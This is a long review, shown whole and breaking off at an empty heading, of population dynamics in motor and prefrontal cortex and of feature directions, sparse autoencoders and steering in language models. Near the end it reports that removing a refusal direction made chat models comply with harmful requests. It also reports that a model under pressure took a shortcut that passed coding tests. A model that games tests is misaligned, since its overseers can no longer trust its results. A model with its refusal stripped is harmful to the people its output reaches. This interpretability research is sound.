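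Rotation also predicts roughly how much cells' tuning changes between preparation and movement. If the starting states of many reaches are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between each cell's tuning at time t and its preparatory tuning is cos(ωt). This begins at 1, falls to 0 after a quarter turn and reaches −1 after half a turn. Over 200 milliseconds at 2.8 Hz it averages about −0.1, and in the recordings the correlation between preparatory and movement tuning was close to zero on average. The match is only approximate because real cells mix several rotations with other components. But the artificial cells that Churchland and colleagues built from random mixtures of their two rotations had the same multi-peaked responses and reversals of preference as real cells.

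### Finding the rule in a trained network

Most computations need more than a simple pattern like rotation. To study them, researchers often use trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Researchers know such a network's equation exactly, but it may have a thousand variables, so knowing it isn't enough to explain the computation.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, propose starting with the places where the network's state hardly moves. If dx/dt = F(x), they define

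q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero only at a fixed point. A computer starts from states that the network visits during the task and adjusts them until q is as small as possible. Simply running the network would find the *attractors*, fixed points that draw in all nearby states. It would miss the *saddles*, which attract along most directions and repel along a few.

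One of their examples has only two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has fixed points, where both rates of change are zero, at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Close to a fixed point the equations are nearly linear, so a small displacement δ follows dδ/dt = Jδ, where J is a matrix of slopes. At (0, 0), J has the rows (0, 1) and (½, −1), and its eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. Displacements therefore grow in one direction and shrink in another, which makes this point a saddle. At the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so every small displacement decays. These two points are attractors, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the states that go to one and the states that go to the other.

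The same method worked on a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three independent signals, each either +1 or −1. The network had 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of signals. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To test whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of an input pulse that flips one signal. As they increased the strength, the network's state passed closer to a saddle, until the pulse was strong enough to move it to the new attractor. Training produced this layout without Sussillo and Barak designing any of it.

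A network can also store information without exact fixed points. One network that averaged its last two inputs stored them on a plane of very slow states. These states drifted noticeably over a 1,000-second run, but a trial lasted only about 30 seconds. Researchers can analyze recurrent language models in the same way.

### One circuit, two decisions

The most influential use of the method is a study of the prefrontal cortex. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys a display of moving, coloured dots. The monkeys answered with an eye movement. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour, so the same dots could require different answers.

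In 388 single-cell and 1,014 multi-cell recordings from in and around the frontal eye field, motion was still present when it was irrelevant, so the brain had not filtered it out before it reached the cells that decide. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion shifted the population further along the "motion" direction of state space than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice, while the moderate motion had a large one. The motion and choice directions each stayed much the same in the two contexts, so the recordings also didn't support the idea that the brain turns one of them so that the two line up only when motion is relevant. The result for colour was clear in only one of the monkeys. In the other, the brain may have filtered colour early.

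Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same task and looked for its fixed points. In each context, these formed a *line attractor*, a row of states. The network can rest anywhere on this line and returns to it when pushed off. The position along the line records the evidence so far, with one choice at each end. Incoming evidence pushes the state off the line, and the context determines how it returns.

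A made-up system with two variables can do the same. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it. In both contexts dy/dt = −y, so the state always returns to the line. In the motion context dx/dt = y, and in the colour context dx/dt = −y. Suppose a pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a pulse of colour moves it to (1, −1).

| Context | What stays constant | Motion pulse ends at | Colour pulse ends at |
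|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | x + y | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | x − y | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Every pulse, relevant or not, first moves the state one unit along the line. The dynamics then double the effect of a relevant pulse and cancel the effect of an irrelevant one. Mante and colleagues call the direction that determines how much of an input's effect lasts the *selection vector*. In this example it is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context.

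This is a good argument for dynamics as the unit of analysis. The prefrontal cells encode motion and colour in both contexts, so even a complete list of what they encode wouldn't explain why only one of them affects the choice. It is less certain that the monkeys' brains use this particular mechanism. In the network, the signals for motion and colour lasted as long as the dots did, whereas in the monkeys they faded earlier. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model to prefrontal recordings and found that they performed equally well. The recurrent dynamics changed with context in one kind, and the inputs changed slightly in the other. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains that input changes affect the decision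 only along the direction selected by the recurrent dynamics, so a small change in that direction can be enough.

### Parts that several tasks share

An animal has far more than two tasks to perform, and a separate set of dynamics for each would be wasteful. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on up to 15 tasks and examined how the fixed points changed as the inputs changed. In a task called MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, remembers it and then responds in that direction. During the memory period the fixed points form a ring, and the state's position on the ring stores the direction. The ring lies in output-null directions, so the network doesn't respond too soon. When the input signals that it is time to respond, the ring rotates into output-potent directions. Driscoll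 and colleagues changed the input gradually from one period to the next and found a ring at every step, which suggests that memory and response use the same ring.

In MemoryAnti, the correct response is in the opposite direction. A network that had learned both tasks used the same ring for each. The two tasks' paths separated earlier, while the stimulus was on, when an unstable fixed point sent the network's state one way or the other depending on the task. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable arrangement like this a *dynamical motif*. Networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs, which suggests that small networks don't share them just to save units.

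In networks whose units could have only positive activity, particular clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster damaged some abilities while sparing others. After training, networks could learn new tasks quickly by recombining old motifs. However, the exact arrangement of fixed points differed from network to network, and results from artificial networks can't show that brains share motifs in the same way.

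Some evidence suggests that brains use inputs to adjust dynamics they already have. In *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, Stine and Jazayeri (2025) describe monkeys that had to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds before responding. Activity in their medial frontal cortex followed much the same path for both intervals, but moved faster for the short one. Cells in the thalamus, a deeper structure that projects there, fired at a steady level that depended on the interval. A steady input can't simply rescale the speed of a linear system, so if the thalamic input sets the speed, the cortical dynamics must be nonlinear. The result differs from reaching, where faster movements did not bring faster rotations in neural activity.

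### Patterns that should not occur

A tuned population can follow any path that some movement would produce. For example, cells tuned to velocity can pass through their states in any order if the hand can speed up, slow down and turn in any order. A dynamical rule is more restrictive because it allows only one next state for a given state and input. A population that rotates anticlockwise shouldn't suddenly turn clockwise, and two paths under the same input can't meet and then separate, although they may appear to cross when plotted in two dimensions.

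In *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces*, Kao, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2015) used this restriction to clean up noisy recordings, much as someone filming a cannonball at dusk can estimate its path better by assuming that it obeys gravity. They fitted a linear rule to two monkeys' neural activity during reaches and used it to predict the next 15 milliseconds of spikes. The rule explained 31% of the variance in one monkey and 29% in the other, compared with 22% and 25% for a forecast that only smoothed the recent activity. The gain is modest because activity that changes slowly is already fairly predictable.

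The benefit was larger in a brain-computer interface. Including the fitted rule in the program that moved the cursor raised the monkeys' performance, measured in bits per second, by 31% and 83% over the best version without it. The monkeys were aiming at a grid of 36 targets, although the rule came from reaches to only eight.

Still, good prediction doesn't show that other patterns of activity are impossible. The population might avoid them only because the monkey never has a reason to produce them, a possibility researchers tested directly in 2025. The input u creates another difficulty, because if the state takes a path the dynamics forbid, an unrecorded region might simply have pushed it there.

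One way to separate the rule from the input is to displace the state and watch how it recovers. Shenoy and Kao explain that this is difficult because the displacement should stay within the patterns the circuit naturally produces, which generally means exciting some cells and inhibiting others with millisecond precision. Ordinary electrical or light stimulation is not matched to those patterns and tends to push the population into states it would never reach by itself.

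## Do rotations in neural activity show a dynamical system?

The rotations that Churchland and colleagues found are the best-known evidence that motor cortex is a dynamical system, but people mean quite different things by that phrase. In the weakest sense, anything that changes over time is a dynamical system, so nobody disputes that motor cortex is one. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, discuss a much stronger claim, the autonomous dynamical systems hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as they describe it, input from outside motor cortex is negligible, so the starting state alone determines the path that the population's activity takes. The hypothesis also includes the claim that the dynamics cause the movement, so disturbing the neurons should disrupt the movement if and only if it changes the part of the activity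 that carries the task's dynamics.

Rotations fit this hypothesis well, but they also fit several others. Some of these require no interaction between the recorded cells, and others involve a real dynamical system that extends well beyond motor cortex.

### Tuned cells with different lags

Churchland and colleagues simulated tuned populations and found no consistent rotation in them, but their simulations left out differences in timing between cells. Moran and Schwartz had fitted a separate lag to each cell and found that the lags varied widely.

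Lags matter because the firing rates of two tuned cells that fire one after the other trace a loop when plotted against each other. Suppose both cells rest at 20 spikes a second and prefer the same direction, but one always fires earlier. During a reach in that direction, their rates might go from (20, 20) to (40, 20), (40, 40), (20, 40) and back to (20, 20). During a reach in a less preferred direction, they might go through (30, 20), (30, 30) and (20, 30) instead. Both loops run anticlockwise, although neither cell affects the other. The loops remain after the first step of jPCA, which subtracts the average over conditions. The subtraction leaves one loop of positive deviations and one of negative deviations, but both still run anticlockwise because reversing a loop's sign doesn't change its direction.

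Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated 200 cells with cosine tuning to hand velocity across 13 reach directions. Each cell's activity rose and fell in a bell-shaped curve. The lags between the cells' activity and hand velocity had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, close to the 70 milliseconds in Moran and Schwartz's data. The simulated population rotated about as convincingly as real recordings do. The rotation grew quickly once the standard deviation of the lags exceeded that of the bell curve.

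jPCA alone can't distinguish a dynamical system from a tuned population with lags. Michaels and colleagues therefore compared how activity in the two depends on the kind of reach. In their dynamical model, which follows Churchland and colleagues' scheme, each reach sets the size and starting phase of two oscillations that all the cells share. Combining one cell's activity from reach 3 with another cell's activity from reach 7 should therefore break up the rotation. In the tuned population, each cell has the same lag for every reach, so mixing reaches doesn't change the order in which the cells become active.

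Their *covariance-matched permutation test* uses this difference:

1. For each cell separately, shuffle the conditions, so that the whole time course from one reach takes the place of another.
2. Swap further pairs of conditions within single cells. Keep a swap only if it brings the covariances between cells closer to their original values, and stop when the match exceeds 95%.
3. Run jPCA on the result and calculate the fit ratio. This is the share of variance that a pure rotation explains, divided by the share that the best linear rule of any kind explains.
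4. Repeat this up to 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled data sets with a higher ratio than the original.

Step 2 is the most important because simple shuffling destroyed the general relationships between cells, which removed the rotation in both models. Restoring the covariances brought the rotation back in the tuned population but not in the dynamical one.

| Activity | Fit ratio | p in the permutation test |
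|---|---|---|
| Cells tuned to velocity, with lags | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Cells tuned to several movement variables, with lags | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Dynamical model with two shared oscillations | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Recurrent network trained to reach | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Recordings from motor and premotor cortex | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

The fit ratio is similar for the cortex (0.77) and the tuned population (0.79). On the permutation test, however, the cortex resembles the dynamical model, which is the best reply to the argument from lags. The test is less decisive against the richer tuned population, which also follows position, acceleration and jerk. That population's p-value of 0.09 is not far from the usual threshold of 0.05, and someone could presumably build a still richer population whose p-value falls below it.

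The test can also wrongly dismiss rotations that came from real dynamics. Michaels and colleagues point out that this would happen if every reach happened to need the same starting phase. The test also generally needs more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions, and some published studies of rotation have no more than 8 conditions.

They trained their recurrent network of 200 units to turn a target position and a go signal into hand velocity, without building in preferred directions or lags. The units' preferred directions changed rapidly after the go signal, yet the population vector still pointed where the simulated hand was going. When the researchers fitted the standard equation for velocity tuning to each unit, it explained 63% of the variance on average and gave a wide range of lags, much as it had for Moran and Schwartz's real cells. A tuned population with lags and a dynamical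 system can therefore be mistaken for each other, so a good tuning fit or rotation fit is weak evidence without a test that the other account would fail.

### Cells that fire in sequence

Rotations may not require tuning. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, reanalyzed one of the 2012 data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by when each one's average activity peaked and found that the order stayed roughly the same from reach to reach. They then divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the groups' average rates against one another, which produced curved paths that resembled the jPCA circles. Shuffling the conditions for each neuron hardly changed the paths.

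Next they simulated 218 cells that had nothing to do with movement. Each cell produced a single bump of activity one millisecond after the cell before it, and the bump's height was random in each condition. jPCA returned circles when the whole sequence began earlier in some conditions than in others, but not when all the cells fired at the same time.

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, explain mathematically why a sequence turns into a curve. In the simplest case, each cell's activity correlates only with that of its immediate neighbours in the firing order. The jth principal component of N such cells then gives the lth cell a weight of

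√(2/(N+1)) × sin(jlπ/(N+1))

For three cells, the weights are (0.50, 0.71, 0.50) in the first component and (0.71, 0, −0.71) in the second. If the cells fire one at a time, by one unit each, the population's state in these two components moves from (0.50, 0.71) to (0.71, 0) to (0.50, −0.71), an arc of about 110 degrees. Firing in order is enough to produce this arc.

Lebedev and colleagues also used their shuffled data to criticize the permutation test. After they shuffled the 2012 recordings, the principal components still traced clear curves, but jPCA returned noise. They attribute this to the subtraction of the average over conditions. If a population runs through nearly the same sequence on every reach, the subtraction removes that sequence. In an extreme case, where half of the cells follow a sine wave and the other half a cosine wave in every condition, the population rotates but jPCA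 with its default settings doesn't detect it. Lebedev and colleagues recovered the rotations from the shuffled recordings by skipping the subtraction, or by delaying half of the conditions by 100 milliseconds. They therefore suspect that the rotations vanished in some of Michaels and colleagues' permutations because jPCA couldn't handle the permuted data.

This objection weakens the test but probably doesn't invalidate it. The tuned population kept its rotations after permutation, so the procedure doesn't always break jPCA, though it might for some kinds of data. The subtraction also has a purpose. A pattern common to all reaches is in effect a single path, which many rules could produce, and it is much harder to find one rule that fits many paths from different starting states. Delaying half of the conditions also adds a timing difference that the recordings didn't contain. But Lebedev and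 colleagues are right that dx/dt = Mx is supposed to describe firing rates. If the average response also influences what the cells do next, it belongs in the equation, along with some account of where it comes from.

Two of their other points are harder to answer. First, they fitted weighted sums of the recorded activity to a figure of eight, and the fit carried over to reaches they had held back. This doesn't show that motor cortex works by producing figures of eight, so a similar fit to rotations doesn't show that it works by producing rotations. Second, they point out that jPCA works on averages over many trials, so it would find rotations even in cells pooled from different monkeys, which can't form one dynamical system.

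A fixed firing order doesn't rule out a dynamical system. Cells could fire in order because they excite one another, because they share an input, or because they belong to successive stages of processing. Kuzmina and colleagues note that the circuits behind rhythmic movement in lobsters and locusts also produce ordered sequences, and those circuits are dynamical systems. The sequence is a plainer description of the data than the rotation, and both the dynamical account and its rivals would have to explain that sequence.

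Kuzmina and colleagues also checked how far the description holds. They modelled the activity of the jth cell in the firing order as a travelling wave:

activity = A × exp(−((t − a − bj)/σ)²)

Here A is the height of the bump, σ is its width, a is the time at which the wave starts and b is the delay from one cell to the next. The wave travels down the sorted list of cells, but not necessarily across the surface of the brain. They found the pattern in all five data sets they examined, which contained 59 recordings in total. But some of these recordings, including some made during grasping, had no consistent rotation across conditions.

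A wave is therefore enough to make the path for one condition curve, but many conditions rotate together only if the average level of activity also differs between conditions by more than the cells' responses vary within each condition. In Kuzmina and colleagues' analysis, whether activity in the somatosensory cortex rotated during grasping also depended on whether the filter used to smooth the spikes was 10 or 20 milliseconds wide. Published studies differ in such processing choices, so reports that activity rotates in one area but not another warrant some caution.

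### Rotations outside motor cortex

Even if the rotations do follow a rule, the connections within motor cortex may not be responsible for it. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes an artificial network that controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. In one task, it had to return the hand to a target after a load pushed the hand about 3 centimetres away. The researchers also trained a version without recurrent connections, whose units couldn't generate a pattern by themselves and so depended on changing signals from the arm.

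Monkeys performed much the same task while the researchers recorded from 553 cells in motor cortex and 219 in the somatosensory and parietal cortex, which process signals from the limb. The table gives the share of variance in the change of activity that each kind of rule explained. The values for joints and muscles are ranges across four monkeys.

| Activity in the posture task | Pure rotation | Any linear rule |
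|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Monkey joint angles and velocities | 0.38–0.54 | 0.45–0.64 |
| Monkey muscles | 0.02–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |

Activity in the network without recurrent connections showed rotations about as clearly as motor cortex did, and so did the motion of the joints. A joint's velocity changes before its position does, so a plot of one against the other rotates in the same direction whichever way the arm moves. A brain area that receives these signals can show rotations because its inputs do. When the simulated arm instead followed a target at constant speed, the offset between velocity and position largely disappeared, and a pure rotation explained only 13% of the variance in the network's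 activity.

To test whether smooth, broadly tuned responses are enough to explain the fit, the researchers also compared the rotations with those in artificial data that had the same covariances as the original data. For the network with recurrent connections, a pure rotation explained 55% of the variance in the original data and 27% in the typical artificial data set. But the network without recurrent connections also passed the test (p = 0.02). Passing therefore suggests that the rotation is more than a by-product of smooth tuning, but it does not show that the cells produce the rotation by interacting with each other.

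The researchers pooled the 553 motor cortical cells from five monkeys, the kind of pooling that Lebedev and colleagues warned about. Pooling didn't create the rotations, because they also appeared when the researchers analysed each monkey separately, though less clearly in one. Still, the good fit to the pooled cells confirms that jPCA can find rotations in cells that don't belong to one circuit.

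jPCA doesn't find rotations everywhere. It finds none in muscle activity, none during reaching in the supplementary motor area, which lies next to the other motor areas and helps to plan movements, and none in the hand area of motor cortex during grasping alone. The rotations therefore provide some information about the systems that have them, but the system may be a loop that runs from the cortex to the arm and back. Even the network without recurrent connections forms a dynamical system together with the arm.

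The rotations start before the hand moves, so feedback from the arm can't explain how they begin, but input from other parts of the brain could. The thalamus is an obvious candidate. In 2020 Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues silenced it in mice reaching for food, and doing so at any stage of the reach disrupted both the cortical activity and the movement. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong hypothesis that motor cortex needs only a starting state. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which the circuit shapes its own activity but still needs continuous input to keep going.

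### Trying to run the activity backwards

All of this evidence concerns paths that the population's activity follows naturally. A more demanding test is whether it can follow any others. Emily Oby, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu and their colleagues ran this test in 2025 with a brain-computer interface.

An interface suits the purpose because the experimenter decides how neural activity moves the cursor. In the two-neuron example from the start, suppose A's firing rate sets the cursor's horizontal position and B's sets its vertical position. The pair's natural cycle then draws an anticlockwise circle on the screen. The experimenter can reward the pair for drawing the circle clockwise instead. The clockwise path contains the same four states, so if the cells merely encode something, they can still reach every state on it. But if the connections between A and B determine what follows each state, the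 clockwise path should be impossible unless some input overrides those connections at every step.

The researchers first found the natural sequences of neural activity in the motor cortex of rhesus monkeys. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), the monkeys then had to move a cursor in ways that followed these sequences and in ways that did not, such as backwards or sideways. They could see the effects of their neural activity on a screen in real time and, according to Carnegie Mellon University, also had visual feedback on how to break the sequence and the incentive of a reward. They still could not break it, even after extended practice. Batista called the work "a direct causal test" of the idea that neural activity has to follow particular sequences.

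This is stronger evidence than any rotation, because the researchers didn't have to infer from a fit that other paths were unavailable. A travelling wave that appears when an analyst sorts the cells doesn't show whether the wave could run in reverse. A general difficulty with brain-computer interfaces can't easily explain the failure either, because monkeys in earlier experiments learned some completely new mappings from neural activity to cursor movement within a few hundred trials.

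In a commentary on the experiment, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) takes the monkeys' failure to mean that these patterns of neural activity "cannot change rapidly", and compares the monkeys to a tennis player whose serve stops improving despite hours of practice. Longer training might change the connections and make new sequences possible. That would be consistent with the dynamical view, under which changing the circuit should change its dynamics.

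The experiment also doesn't show where the constraint lies, because the researchers changed the task but didn't manipulate the neurons or their inputs directly. The monkeys may have failed because the connections in motor cortex are too strong for any input to override, or because the areas that feed motor cortex can't produce the input that a reversed path would need.

Modelling from 2026 suggests that the second possibility deserves attention. The modellers trained recurrent networks to move a cursor to eight targets using feedback about the cursor's position. They then changed the mapping from the networks' activity to the cursor, as experimenters do with monkeys, and let the networks adjust only their input connections. The typical network recovered about 90% of its lost performance on mappings that read out directions in which its activity already varied a lot, and about 40% on mappings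 that read out other directions.

This matches the behaviour of real monkeys. But the networks also learned some mappings of the first kind much faster than others, although the same directions of activity were available for all of them. The difference depended on *controllability*, which is how easily inputs can push the activity along the directions that the new mapping needs. A network's dynamics partly determine its controllability, since they can amplify a push in one direction and cancel it in another. So a limit on learning may reflect both the dynamics and the available inputs. The modellers predict that fast learning depends more on changes upstream of motor cortex, such as a new way of converting visual errors into input, than on changes to the connections within motor cortex.

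### Different patterns for the same command

With a brain-computer interface, researchers can also compare the two views on a single command. In an ordinary movement, nobody knows exactly how the spinal cord converts cortical activity into force. Athalye et al. instead trained rhesus monkeys to control a cursor through an interface that turned their motor cortical activity into a force-like command. At each instant, the command changed the cursor's velocity, roughly as a muscle acts on a limb. Because the researchers had chosen the conversion, they knew exactly which patterns of activity produced each command.

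They found that the monkeys issued exactly the same command with different patterns in different movements. The dynamical view can explain this. If each pattern also determines what comes next, two movements that share one command but differ in the following one need to pass through different states. Suppose that in the two-neuron rule the command is A's rate alone. The states (20, 30) and (20, 10) both issue a command of 20, but the rule takes the first to (10, 20) and the second to (30, 20), so the next commands are 10 and 30. A cell whose rate depended only on the current command would fire at the same rate in both states. A does this, but B doesn't.

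Athalye et al. assume that one rule holds for every movement, with added input and noise that researchers usually can't measure. This leaves some room for a tuned account, in which B might encode some other feature of the movement, and for an input-driven account, in which another brain area selects the pattern. The result does exclude a fixed dictionary with one pattern for each command.

Recordings from monkeys turning a hand pedal show something similar for natural movement. In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025) compared the distance between every pair of neural states during cycling with the distance between the corresponding movements, scaling each so that the average distance was 1. When the movements at two moments were nearly identical (less than 0.1 apart), the neural states were anywhere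 from 0.02 to 1.46 apart. For example, the neural states before and after a bout of pedalling were clearly different, even though the hand was stationary at the bottom of the cycle both times. Very different movements always had different neural states, which is why movement can be decoded from neural activity.

Perkins and colleagues put these ideas into a decoder called MINT, which estimates behaviour from spikes. Older decoders such as the population vector rely on directions in state space that correlate with, say, hand velocity. MINT instead uses a library of neural trajectories from earlier recordings, each paired with its accompanying behaviour, and matches incoming spikes to a state on one trajectory or between two. This method assumes that neural activity occupies only a small part of its state space and usually flows through each part of that region in a particular direction.

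MINT should have done poorly if those assumptions were badly wrong. Across nine data sets from motor, sensory and cognitive tasks, it beat every other method with explicit assumptions in every comparison, and highly flexible machine-learning methods in 37 of 42. The flexible methods can learn almost any structure from enough data, so MINT's advantage suggests that its assumptions about structure were roughly right.

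Good decoding is only indirect evidence about mechanism, for both MINT and velocity tuning. MINT's assumptions would hold if the population's own connections guided its activity, but also if the population received the same sequence of inputs whenever the animal repeated a movement. MINT's library is also limited to what the animal has already done. Perkins and colleagues found that generalising to new tasks was sometimes difficult or impossible, both for MINT and for traditional decoders. On their account, the population may enter a new part of state space for a new task, and earlier recordings contain no information about the flow there.

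### Observing, modelling and perturbing

Recordings can rule out some accounts. Activity in motor cortex rotates, but the activity of tuned cells without lags doesn't, so that version of the tuning account is wrong. Averaged recordings are poor at distinguishing the remaining accounts, because a rule, a shared input and a chain of processing stages can all make cells fire in the same order. Lebedev and colleagues mention that trial-to-trial correlations between cells could help. Cells in two different monkeys can have the same average sequence, but a delay in one monkey's activity on a given trial wouldn't predict a delay in the other's.

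A model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce rotations. The artificial populations in these studies rotate because of lagged tuning, firing order alone, recurrent connections or feedback from an arm, so none of these is necessary. Kuzmina and colleagues distinguish a model of the data from a model of the cortex. They say that their travelling wave models only the data, and that the same may be true of dx/dt = Mx, however well it fits. Adding recurrent connections makes a model look more like a brain but doesn't settle whether it models the cortex, since the network without them also rotated.

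Perturbations can show what neural activity depends on and which other paths it can take. Silencing the thalamus in mice suggests that motor cortex does not run on its own, and the monkeys' failure to reverse their neural activity suggests that it cannot visit its states in any order. Both results fit a population that has strong dynamics of its own but also needs continuous input. Displacement experiments could measure how much the dynamics and the input each contribute. These experiments are extremely difficult in monkeys but take only a few lines of code in an artificial network.

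## The case for features and directions in language models

Much of the evidence for the feature view comes from experiments that push a language model's activity along a chosen direction. On this view, a token's activation is approximately a sum of directions, and each direction stands for a variable that the model uses, a *feature*:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x is the activation, each d is a fixed direction in state space, and each f is the strength of one feature in the current text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. Its features might include tennis, England and a decisive victory, while the strengths of "cats" and "algebraic geometry" would be zero.

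The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that activations have this form. It concerns how features combine, so the model can still use them in nonlinear calculations. It also suits the additive design of the residual stream, since a later layer can measure a feature with one weighted sum of the stream's entries.

### More features than dimensions

A language model presumably needs far more features than its residual stream has entries. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 entries per token, so it could have only 4,096 features if each needed a direction at right angles to all the others. *Superposition* is the proposal that models fit in more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

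A stream with two entries, for example, can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. In this table, every active feature has a strength of 2.

| Active features | Activation | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
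| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one active feature, the correct reading is 2 and the false readings are negative, so a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero can remove them. With two active features, both readings are half what they should be. With three, the features cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible because few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text. More dimensions also greatly reduce interference. The cosine between two of the directions above is −0.5, but for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions it is typically about 0.016 in size. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out that the model still has to tolerate the remaining interference.

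Superposition would also explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. Each unit's axis overlaps slightly with many directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features don't line up with units, researchers have to find their directions some other way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from activations, without labels:

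1. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations x from one place, such as the residual stream at layer 19.
2. Encode each activation as z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has one entry for each direction in the dictionary, so it is usually much longer than x.
3. Decode z as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, each with a length of 1, and z gives their strengths.
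4. Adjust W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec to make the following objective as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j

5. For each entry of z, read the texts that activate it most strongly and work out what they have in common.

The first term of the objective is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty that encourages sparsity, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

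The two-entry stream shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so the activation (2, 0) equals both 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first, which uses only one feature. The penalty also makes that feature's strength too low. With d₁ alone at strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the SAE's strength is 1.9 instead of 2. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this shrinkage as making the recovered concepts less accurate. Many newer SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest few entries of z.

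Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 500 million tokens of text at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their smaller dictionaries had about 33,000 directions, eight times the number of entries in the residual stream, and the sparsest settings used 64 directions at a time. No amount of text would let an SAE separate two features that always occur together because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, reconstruction alone gives no reason to split them.

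### Adding and removing directions

Tuning studies in animals mostly couldn't show that the nervous system used the information in a cell's firing rate, because nobody could push a whole population's activity along a chosen direction. In a language model, a researcher can add a direction d to an activation vector x by replacing x with x + αd, called *steering*, or remove it by replacing x with x − (x·d)d. If d represents a variable that the model uses, both changes should affect behaviour predictably.

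In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in open chat models by comparing their activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, compared steering along a meaningful direction with an equally large push in a random one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the predicted hour from the model's probabilities for the next token. They then shifted the activation at the weekday along a direction that separated late times from early ones. Pushing towards "early" made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier, pushing towards "late" made it 1.1 hours later, and the effects were consistent across 12 openings. A random push of the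 same size changed it by less than 0.03 hours, so the effect came from the direction and not from disturbing the model in general.

Steering doesn't always work as expected. *Under Pressure* (2026) tested it on four questions that offered the model a shortcut. Adding a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a model with 2 billion weights, but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in one with 0.8 billion. Four questions are too few to explain the difference, but they show that a vector can affect behaviour without doing what its label suggests. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction may accurately distinguish two emotions in the activations even if steering along it doesn't change the emotion of the text.

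The most convincing studies combine reading with steering. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder, the model was given coding tasks it could not complete legitimately, and its activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt until it took a shortcut that passed the tests. Steering confirmed that the direction helped cause such shortcuts.

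### Separate computations in shared units

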